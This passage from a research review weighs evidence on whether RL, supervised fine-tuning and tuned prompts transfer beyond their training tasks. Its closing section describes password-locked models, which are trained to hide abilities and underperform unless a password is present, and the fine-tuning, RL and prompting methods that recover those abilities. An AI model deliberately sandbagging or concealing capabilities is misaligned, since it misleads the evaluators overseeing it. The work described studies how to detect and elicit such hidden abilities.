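| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
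| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| DELTA (programming) | −0.2 | +4.3 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Several of these changes are small enough to be noise. Gemma also improved much less in mathematics, by about two points on average compared with twelve for Qwen, so it had less to transfer. But that smaller gain doesn't explain why Gemma lost eight points on MC-TACO and gained nine on ToolUse.

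RL caused forgetting in both models, which got worse at following instructions and spotting invented claims, and did worse on two safety tests. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen model made the correct tool call but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong. An example from HaluEval is harder to attribute to format. The model had to check a false answer about which of two magazines started first, and it was given the older magazine's dates. The base model flagged the answer as false, but the RL model accepted it while still following the required format.

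SFT did more damage, lowering Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all 14. Both models scored exactly 0.0% on HaluEval and Science, which again suggests unreadable answers. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that they were closer to the smaller Qwen's own output than to Gemma's, so imitating them changed Qwen less. That's plausible, but with only two base models, it's hard to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

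Some results differ from those of the earlier study, which should lower confidence in both studies. SFT now did much better than RL in mathematics, with 63.0% against 33.1% on AIME 2024, whereas Huan and colleagues had found RL slightly ahead. On MC-TACO, SFT raised Qwen's score by 17 points instead of lowering it by 30. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 54.3% on ACPBench, not 10.7%, so RL's 12-point gain in planning was a relative gain of 22%, compared with the 511% used in the index.

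The rule that RL generalises and SFT doesn't is therefore too strong. In both studies, RL preserved more of what the base models could do. But in the newer one, Qwen also gained less in competition mathematics from RL than from SFT, and a method that changes a model less will usually disturb its other abilities less. To show that RL itself is safer, an experiment would have to compare the two methods at equal gains on the target task.

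### Training on science, logic, puzzles and chat

If RL on mathematics sometimes helps elsewhere, training elsewhere might also help mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic problems were of the knights-and-knaves type, in which some people always lie and the others never do, and the puzzles came from 36 kinds of generated task. These are the gains in percentage points between the first and last training steps:

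| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by around 20 points regardless of the training data. Large gains on logic and puzzles required training on those tasks. Logic training raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while models trained on other domains scored between 26% and 33%.

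Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model saw so much mathematics in pre-training that RL on almost anything would bring out its mathematical ability, but that it saw little like the logic problems and puzzles. If they are right, the gains in mathematics come from eliciting ability the model already had.

Much of the elicitation may have been fairly trivial. Some of the 20-point gain may just reflect the model learning to give answers that this test could score. The base model started at about 40% on MATH500 in this study, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model at 71.6%, higher than any of the four models in the table scored at the end of training. Yang and colleagues' mathematics model also scored 66.3% in the training log but 82.8% in a later table, so their measurements during training probably understated what the model could do.

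The GPQA column has the same problem. Its questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The base model started at around 10% and reached about 20% after training on mathematics or logic. Because that is still below chance, the gains are not evidence of better scientific reasoning.

Yin and colleagues provide better evidence that some of the gain in mathematics is real. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed the prompts and the reward separately. In one run, the model answered mathematics problems and a program checked the final answers. In another, it answered ordinary chat prompts, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, graded the replies without reference answers.

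Training on mathematics raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%, and training on chat raised it to 79.2%. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20% in both runs, while format errors were rare to begin with, at 1.8%. A gain of seven or eight points on 500 problems is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and fewer format errors can account for only about one point of it.

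Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have scored good reasoning higher, so chat training probably rewarded some correct reasoning. Even so, the model got better at mathematics problems without training on them. Mathematics training also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training data contained almost no programming. Yin and colleagues sorted errors only for MATH500, so it is unclear how much of the HumanEval gain comes from format.

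Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat replies, mathematics training with the answer checker raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. Rewarding correct final answers evidently leaves out much of what makes a reply useful.

SFT did badly here too. Fine-tuning the same base model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered its MATH500 score to 65.8% and its GPQA-Diamond score from 43.4% to 10.1%, well below the score expected from guessing.

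### Losing one domain while learning another

Yang and colleagues also trained their model on one domain after another. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further RL on mathematics reduced that to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Science training lowered the logic score by eight points when it came before logic training and by five when it came after.

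The model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic finished with 27.0% on science and 63.8% on logic. The model trained on logic, then mathematics, then science scored 36.7% and 87.3%. Mixing all three domains gave 40.0% and 95.4%, though the mathematics score was about two points lower than after training on mathematics alone. As with the supervised mixtures in the previous section, varied training data protected the model from forgetting, and this protection was still needed with RL.

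The task may also matter more than the subject. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove exercises from mathematics textbooks. The model could search the relevant book and read sections while it worked. A judge model compared each proof with a reference solution and counted it as correct only if it passed eight separate reviews.

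Accuracy rose by 31.5 points on new exercises from books used in training and by 20.0 points on exercises from other books. It rose by 29.9 points on probability and statistics, which Kong and colleagues had kept out of the training. The gains were 1.7 and 2.3 points on two benchmarks that also require a model to work through long material but contain different kinds of task.

The skill transferred almost fully to new subjects but hardly at all to new kinds of task. Part of the skill was using a textbook. Before training, the model did worse with a textbook than without one (51.5% against 55.7%), presumably because it was bad at looking things up. But the trained model reached 71.7% without a textbook, so it must also have become better at writing proofs.

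### From puzzles to hard mathematics

Most of these experiments measured only Pass@1. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used Pass@32 to look for new ability. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT only on four kinds of grid-based logic puzzle, then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems.

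The model first learned to imitate puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then trained on the puzzles with RL. The imitation stage came first because the model could solve almost no puzzles by itself, so RL would have had almost nothing to reward. One version of the RL stage gave a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL, to stop the model from settling on a single approach.

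| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29.0 |
| After SFT and RL with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 |

Pass@32 more than doubled, although the added training included no mathematics problems. SFT accounted for seven of the 20 points gained. On AIME 2025, SFT accounted for nearly all of the gain, raising Pass@32 from 34.0% to 73.1%, and the better RL version added less than four points. These results are hard to reconcile with a rule that SFT only memorises.

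The imitated solutions contained habits useful in both domains. Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label the steps in the model's reasoning, such as computing, checking or abandoning an approach. On the hard mathematics problems, the base model averaged 2.8 steps. After learning to imitate puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 and had begun to check its work and try out tentative ideas. Its knowledge of mathematics must have come from earlier training, since the puzzles contained none.

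The extra gain from the bonus is less certain. Ordinary RL and RL with the bonus both solved the same 20 of the 100 problems at least once. The bonus version alone solved another 16, and ordinary RL alone solved nine. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would happen by chance more than one time in five.

The proposed mechanism also rests on few cases. Ordinary RL cut tentative ideas by 70% and backtracking by 80%, and the bonus restored much of both. But on the 16 problems that only the version trained with the bonus solved, three of its 24 correct solutions contained the patterns that Maniparambil and colleagues associate with recovering from a dead end.

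Even 36% at Pass@32 sits beside a Pass@1 of 3.2%. A user who asked once would almost never get a correct answer.

### Whether RL adds ability

RL can only reward answers that the model produces during training, which is a reason to expect it to bring out existing abilities rather than add new ones. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that RL models did better with few attempts at each problem, but base models solved more problems with many. If so, RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model loses the ability to solve some that it previously solved only rarely. In contrast, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that after unusually long RL training, models solved more problems than their base models even with many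 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
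| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

After reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose on every benchmark, while pass@1024 rose on three and fell on two. The base model needed a great many attempts per problem to overtake the RL model, which was still ahead at 256 attempts on AIME 2024.

The AIME results are weak evidence for either side. Each exam has only 30 questions, and the changes in Pass@1024 come from two questions per exam. For three of these four questions, the difference is between no correct answers in 1,024 attempts and one, two or three. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get about one right in 1,024 attempts, and some of these correct answers may be due to chance.

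BoxNet is better evidence because a model is much less likely to succeed by luck. It must plan a complete list of moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets. After RL on mathematics, Qwen solved 51 of the 100 problems at least once, up from 34. That rise of 17 is about two and a half standard errors, even if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised the figure to 67. Neither training set included planning, so the gain in coverage also showed transfer.

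After reinforcement learning, Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. It became less reliable on the problems it could already solve but began to solve 14 new ones. One of these requires moving three boxes, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. The base model failed this problem all 1,024 times, while the RL model succeeded 749 times.

This still doesn't prove that RL created the ability from nothing. A model with a true success rate of 0.29% has about a 5% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, so the base model may have been able to produce the right plan, but very rarely. By Li and Liu's definition, the training counts as creating the ability if the base model gets 1,000 attempts, but perhaps not if it gets a million.

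Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the RL model's methods were new by having a language model group solutions to 240 questions by approach, with 16 solutions per question from each of the base and RL models. The RL model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the RL model's solutions took an approach that was not among the base model's 16 solutions. This figure overstates how many were new, because an approach that the base model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

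RL can also make a model fail every attempt at a problem it sometimes solved before. One CodeContests problem requires a program that adds up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its programs sorted the list first to save time. After RL on mathematics and programming together, the model failed every time because all of its programs were too slow, even though the same training raised its Pass@1 on the benchmark from 19.7% to 31.6%.

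## Prompts written or tuned for one task

A prompt has no effect after it is removed, so testing whether a gain transfers requires using the same prompt on new questions from the same task, on a different task, or with a different model on the same task. A prompt can succeed in one of these settings and fail in the others. For example, a description of a bank's 77 message types might help many models sort that bank's messages but not help them with any other task.

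### How a program tunes a prompt

People write many prompts by hand, but a program can also search for a good one, which researchers call automatic prompt optimisation. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, use a fairly typical method. They divide a task's examples into a training set, a validation set (also called a development set) and a test set, which the search doesn't use. One model, the solver, answers the training and validation questions with a starting prompt. A second model, the optimiser, reads the solver's answers alongside the correct ones and proposes a revised prompt. The solver then answers the same questions with the revision, and the optimiser revises it again after seeing which answers became right or wrong. After at most three rounds, the program usually returns the revision with the highest validation score.

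GEPA, a popular optimiser, keeps and revises a pool of prompts that each do best on some of the examples. The method in *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps only revisions that raise the validation score. Some programs leave the instructions unchanged and only add examples that the model has already solved.

The search can overfit, producing a prompt that suits the examples used in the search better than it suits the task. Shi and colleagues observe that when an optimiser keeps revising a prompt in response to errors, it gradually fills the prompt with details of particular examples, and progress stops after a few steps. Their program therefore rewrites the prompt in a shorter, more abstract form after five rejections in a row. An optimiser can also copy answers into the prompt. In one experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let their optimiser see the test questions,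 and test accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it could not see them.

Even if no prompt contains such details, choosing the prompt with the highest score exaggerates the gain. Suppose ten revisions would all get 60% of questions right in the long run, and a developer tries each on 50 questions. The best of the ten will typically score about 71% by luck, or somewhat less if the prompts tend to fail on the same questions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that scores are least reliable when there are few examples. A test set protects against this only if it isn't used to choose the prompt. Shi and colleagues tested several of their best prompts and reported the highest test result, so their final scores are probably a little too high.

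### New questions from the same task

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a gain from prompt optimization remains on unfamiliar topics. The agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Each report gets a reward between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets 0, and the reward for a right one depends mainly on whether the links work and whether the cited pages are relevant and support the claims.

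GEPA revised the agent's two prompts using 24 training tasks and chose among seven versions by their reward on 24 validation tasks. The best version raised the validation reward by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 test tasks, on topics absent from both sets, it raised the reward by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781. It did better than the starting prompts on 287 test tasks and worse on 147, though some of those losses are presumably chance because the agent's reports vary from run to run. Two more searches with different random seeds gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The improvement is therefore real, but on average it was only half as large on the test tasks as in validation.

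Nearly half the text of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions, but the list probably doesn't explain the shortfall. It could hardly have raised the validation score, because the training and validation tasks had no topics in common. It didn't help much on the training questions either, where the winning prompt raised the reward by 0.090, because the agent already answered about 92% of them correctly with the starting prompt.

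The winning prompt's gain over the starting prompt was 0.123 larger in validation than on the test. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to choosing the prompt on a small validation set with noisy scores, and their averages fit that explanation. The starting prompt scored 0.030 lower in validation than on the test, and the winning prompt scored 0.093 higher, which together account for the difference.

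The useful part of the prompt seems to have been a few rules about citing, such as checking that the cited page supports the specific claim and giving each claim its own citation. On 200 of the test tasks, the agent's scores for working links, relevance and factual support each rose by about 0.09, while its share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%.

Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller shortfall in 17 searches on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points in validation and 5.2 on the test, about two-thirds as much. They also counted how many test answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points.

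| Benchmark | Solver | Validation | Test | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hearsay (US evidence law) | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU (six academic subjects) | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |
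| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints) | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |

GPT-4o-mini answered one fewer hearsay question correctly, but 17 of its 49 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The prompt doesn't cause all such changes, since some answers also changed when Mitra and Mahmud reran a prompt without editing it.

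The overall average combines very different results. In the four rows for PUPA and IFBench, accuracy rose by an average of about 17 points on the validation set and 16 on the test set. In the other five rows, it rose by an average of 8.6 points on the validation set and 0.2 on the test set. This is probably because a prompt can specify which private details to remove or include a reminder to obey every constraint, but it can't easily make a model better at competition mathematics. Some of the IFBench gain may also come from format, because the grader reads only the text after a particular marker. Most of these test sets have fewer than 50 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

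### Different tasks

A prompt that works on new questions may still be useless for a neighbouring task. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a model rearranges blocks one at a time. They used chain-of-thought prompts, which contain worked examples with the reasoning written out or ask the model to reason step by step. In the easiest problems, every block starts on the table and the model must build a single stack in a given order. The table shows the percentage of 261 such problems solved.

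| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No examples, with "let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| How to check each step of any plan | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| A method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| A method for this class of problem only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, a prompt with a method for any Blocksworld problem (put every block on the table, then build the required stacks) did nearly as well as the most specific prompt with the two GPT models and better with Claude. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that only the most specific prompt comes near the full gain. Examples of checking a plan, which contain no particular method for arranging blocks, had little effect or made results worse.

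The examples in these prompts used small stacks of blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the test stacks grew taller, even though the same procedure solves those too. When problems could begin with any arrangement of blocks, the general method brought no meaningful improvement.

Stechly and colleagues infer that the models were matching patterns in the examples rather than learning the procedure. As support, they cite an arithmetic test in which five models correctly solved all 118 of the one-digit sums needed for longer expressions. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five, still failed on the long expressions. This makes it less likely that the failures came from an accumulation of small arithmetic errors, but doesn't rule this out, because a model can do a sum correctly on its own and still make a mistake in the middle of a long expression, such as miscopying the remaining terms.

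The failures of 2024 were a limitation of the models tested, and we can't assume that current models would fail in the same way. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have reached parity with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks. That claim is based on *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which includes Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, though parity on average doesn't mean that the models solved the largest ones. But a model's ability to plan without worked examples doesn't show how far such examples would help on a task that is still hard for it.

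Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, tested more direct transfer between tasks. Their agent, which uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moves around a small grid world. Its five tasks are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, put one object next to another, and pick up one object before going to another. The last two are compound tasks because each includes going to things and picking them up. The researchers tuned prompts on each task and tried them on the others.

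Putting one object next to another was the hardest task. In the main experiment, the agent succeeded 8% of the time with a detailed starting prompt and up to 72.5% of the time with a tuned one. In the transfer test, a prompt tuned on this task scored 65.0% at opening doors, compared with 54.2% for the starting prompt and 62.5% for a prompt tuned on doors. The same prompt scored 90.8% at picking things up, below the starting prompt's 96%. Each score comes from 120 attempts, so even the 11-point gain on doors could be due to chance.

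Fernandes and colleagues report that prompts tuned on the compound tasks did best on other tasks, and suggest that these prompts contain advice about navigation and planning that every task needs. That's plausible, but a high score on another task doesn't by itself show that tuning helped. The detailed starting prompt already explained how to succeed at all five tasks, and the agent was already good at the easy ones.

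Prompts tuned on opening doors did not transfer well, probably because rules about keys and locks are useless elsewhere. Transfer also failed on the hardest task, putting objects together, where no prompt tuned on another task raised success above 15%. The simpler tasks include parts of this one, but an agent's failures at them don't show what goes wrong when it has to combine those parts. These results fit the view that gains transfer to the extent that tasks share components, provided the errors made during tuning show which components matter.

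Gains on chess puzzles also may not carry over to ordinary play. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on puzzles, then had three of the improved models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. A puzzle has a winning move or sequence to find, while ordinary play often offers no win and mainly requires avoiding mistakes. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's best move. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had improved most on puzzles, lost an average of 0.53 pawns per move with its tuned prompt and 0.56 with the original. None of the three models improved significantly on this measure. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, because it used only 30 games per prompt and the model made at most ten moves in each.

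Even two sets of short programming problems may be too different for a prompt tuned on one to help much with the other. *EEVEE* (2026) tuned prompts on four benchmarks, including HumanEval, and tested them on MBPP, a similar benchmark. EEVEE's prompts raised the score from 69.3% to 70.4%, while prompts from two other optimisers lowered it to 68.2% and 67.5%. All three changes are small enough to be noise.

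### Different models

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether a chess prompt tuned for one model helps others. They used 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess, half for tuning and half for testing, and tried six optimisers on eight models. Each model received the position and a list of legal moves as text. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move in the reference solution. All models began with the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

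Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% with its best optimiser. But when the researchers gave its best prompt to the other seven models, five did worse. The best prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. The largest took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% it averaged with the best optimiser applied to it directly.

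Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it wasn't tuned for, and fell in 16. Lesort and colleagues picked the prompts by their scores on the same puzzles used for the final test, which exaggerates each prompt's gain on its own model more than its effect on others.

The study doesn't establish why the two prompts behaved so differently, but its other results offer a clue. The optimiser that worked best for Flash Lite produced prompts that were mostly solved examples. Another optimiser, which adds only solved examples, also raised Flash Lite's score by six points but cut GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. With the original instruction, Flash Lite wrote about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) per position and Luna about 1,500. Examples that go straight to the answer might suit a model that already answers immediately but discourage reasoning in one that benefits from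 it. Jev can't make formatting mistakes, so advice about chess may have been the only way for a prompt to improve its score. Nobody has tested either explanation.

Other studies also report uneven transfer between models. *RLPE* (2026) trained one model to write puzzle-solving prompts for another, gpt-oss-20b. The prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.8 points and the larger gpt-oss-120b's by 12.3. GPT-5-nano gained only 1.2 points on average, and three models from other families or versions lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points. These losses occurred even though the prompt-writing model had seen each new model's own attempts before writing for it and so had a chance to adapt.

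Other results show better transfer between models. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts tuned for Qwen3-8B usually also helped Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts tuned for three other vision models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B than a prompt that a rival optimiser had tuned for that model. The prompt that the study's own optimiser had tuned directly for Qwen3.5-4B still scored highest.

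Whether a tuned prompt works on another model may depend on which part was tuned. *APO-DD* (2026) describes prompts for sorting a group chat into separate conversations, tuned for Qwen3.5-9B and then used unchanged with Gemma-4-12B. With Gemma, the tuned instructions for deciding which messages belong together still beat the starting prompt in almost every case. A tuned message layout consistently helped Qwen, but usually made Gemma perform worse than with the original layout. Advice about a task may therefore transfer better than a layout tuned for one model, although one pair of models isn't much evidence.

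### Whether a prompt can reach an underlying capability

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't strengthen an ability stored in them, but like fine-tuning it can elicit one. Stechly and colleagues provide good evidence of this, despite their scepticism about worked examples. They asked GPT-4-Turbo whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had either flipped it or left it alone. The model was right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding "let's think step by step" raised this to 96%. The same phrase raised its score from 10% to 53% on a task of joining the last letters of several words.

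The phrase contains no information about coins or letters, so the model must already have been able to do these tasks. Worked examples with incorrect reasoning were almost as good as correct ones, scoring 97% against 99% on coins and 48% against 51% on letters, so the examples can't have been teaching the method. They probably got the model to write out intermediate steps, which helps with many tasks.

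A gain from such a general habit could transfer to many tasks, as long as the new task uses the same prompt and benefits from the habit. The chess results may be another example of elicitation, since the three prompts that gave Flash Lite its largest gain averaged 930 characters, which is too short to teach a model much chess.

The opposing argument is that a longer prompt can supply the method itself. On the block-stacking problems, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score only from 3.8% to 5.0%, while demonstrating the general method raised it to 51.3%, so most of the gain depended on the prompt's content. The grid-world agent's tuned prompts may also have contained rules that it would not have worked out alone, because the models that revised them had a description of the world's physical rules that the agent was not given.

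The dictionary test from Greenblatt and colleagues is useful but inconclusive for a prompt that contains a complete solution procedure. Such a prompt is less like a dictionary than a list of answers would be, because the model still has to apply the procedure to each problem. A good score then shows that the model can follow a written method, which is a real ability and probably useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model can find the method itself.

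An experimenter can test whether a gain depends on the method given in a prompt by removing the method while keeping the general advice, format instructions and request for step-by-step reasoning. If the gain remains, the model must be supplying the method. The result will depend on the model as well as the prompt. For example, instructions for stacking blocks could give GPT-4 a method it lacked but be unnecessary for GPT-5 if it can work out the method itself.

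## Experiments in which small training sets had wide effects

When fine-tuning or a prompt brings out an ability, the experimenter usually can't tell how much of it the model had beforehand. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding a known ability in a model, then testing what restores it. Such experiments provide the best evidence against the claim that narrow training has only narrow effects. In some of them, a single worked example restored most of a model's skill at programming or mathematics.

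*Password-locked models*, an early post on the idea by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives two reasons to build such models: to test whether capability evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues train a capable model on two sets of examples at once. In the first set, a fixed sentence, the password, appears before and after each problem, and the model learns to imitate good answers. In the second, the password is missing or replaced by a different sentence, and the model learns to imitate a much weaker model. After this training, the model should answer well only when the password is present. They then fine-tune this locked model without the password and measure how much of its performance returns.

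The experiments covered four tasks: writing programs, solving problems from the MATH benchmark, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For MATH, the researchers locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by training it to imitate the smaller Pythia-1B. The locked model solved about 3% of the problems without the password and about 45% with it.

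On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training repeated the demonstration hundreds of times, so this was more than one small adjustment to the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of repetitions by test score, which slightly inflates the results but can't explain gains this large.

MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, and even without the password the locked model chose the right letter about a third of the time. One correct letter is therefore only weak evidence that the model is being trained to answer well. A well-written program is stronger evidence, because the weak model would almost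 never produce one.

### Recovery beyond the training subject

Greenblatt and colleagues then divided MATH into three groups of topics (algebra, geometry and numbers) and, separately, by difficulty. They divided MMLU into four groups of subjects. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics. In each case, they trained on 512 demonstrations from only one part and averaged the scores over all the parts.

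On MATH, the average score rose from about 3% to about 45% whichever of the three topics the demonstrations came from, roughly the same as after training on all three. If algebra training had restored only algebra, the average would have been around 17%. For the model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either one raised the average from about 5% to between 25% and 30%, close to the result of training on both. Recovery on MMLU depended more on which subject the demonstrations came from. Training also spread strongly to other parts of a task with far fewer than 512 demonstrations.

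A single password might create a single lock covering every part, so Greenblatt and colleagues also gave each part its own password and trained the model to answer badly if the password belonged to a different part. Demonstrations from one part still restored performance on the others. Some of these locks were weak, particularly where the model could not easily tell the parts apart. With a separate password for each difficulty level, the model already solved about 31% of MATH problems without any password, which left much less to recover. The locks were stronger for separate topics and for programming versus mathematics, where accuracy without a password was about 3% and 5% respectively, and training on one part still restored the rest.

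In another version, the language and notation of the problem replaced the password. The model learned to give good answers to problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with a different mathematical notation. A few good Spanish demonstrations were enough to make it solve Spanish problems, although it had never seen a correct answer in that form during locking.

A model that is locked, or trained to underperform, on some subjects can also underperform on others. When Greenblatt and colleagues left one category out of the locking data, the model also answered badly in that category, and restoring its performance there took about as many demonstrations as in a category they had locked directly.

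### Where recovery fell short

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but usually fell well short of its own performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations from Llama-7B did not close the gap.

Scores on code critiques also fell short, even with good demonstrations, probably because the locked model had learned its good critiques from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than fine-tuning on the reference critiques alone. Demonstrations written by that stronger model restored nearly the full score. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which counted a critique as correct if its text was similar enough to the reference. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the same similarity, so it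 could have taught the model to score well on this measure as well as to find mistakes.

An evaluator without good demonstrations can still reward good answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, then trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques. It worked less well on MATH, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and so rarely gave a correct answer to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to produce random text instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning did not recover its abilities.

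In 2025, a different team made hidden abilities harder to recover. Alongside ordinary password locks, they used circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted unless the password is present. They compared prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering (altering a network's internal signals while it runs) as ways to recover the abilities.

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, prompting could recover the ability from both kinds of locked model, although the tougher lock took more effort and combining methods helped. Steering did not work. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the tougher lock. This may be because a prompt has to change only one letter in a multiple-choice answer, while a program can fail if the model lapses at any point in a long text.

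This team studied which methods recover a hidden ability, but did not test whether recovering it in one subject restores it in others. Most of the evidence that it does still comes from the simpler locks.

### Hidden skills and missing skills

A model that has never learned a skill may respond to fine-tuning very differently from one that has been taught to hide it. The easiest way for a model to learn a password lock is probably to leave its ability intact and add a password check that determines whether it uses that ability or imitates a weak model. Training on a good answer without the password conflicts with that check, and the simplest correction is to stop imitating the weak model altogether. If algebra and geometry both depend on the same check, removing it for one removes it for the other. This could happen even if the two subjects have separate passwords, because several passwords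 could control the same check. A model that never learned geometry has no hidden geometry ability for this training to restore.

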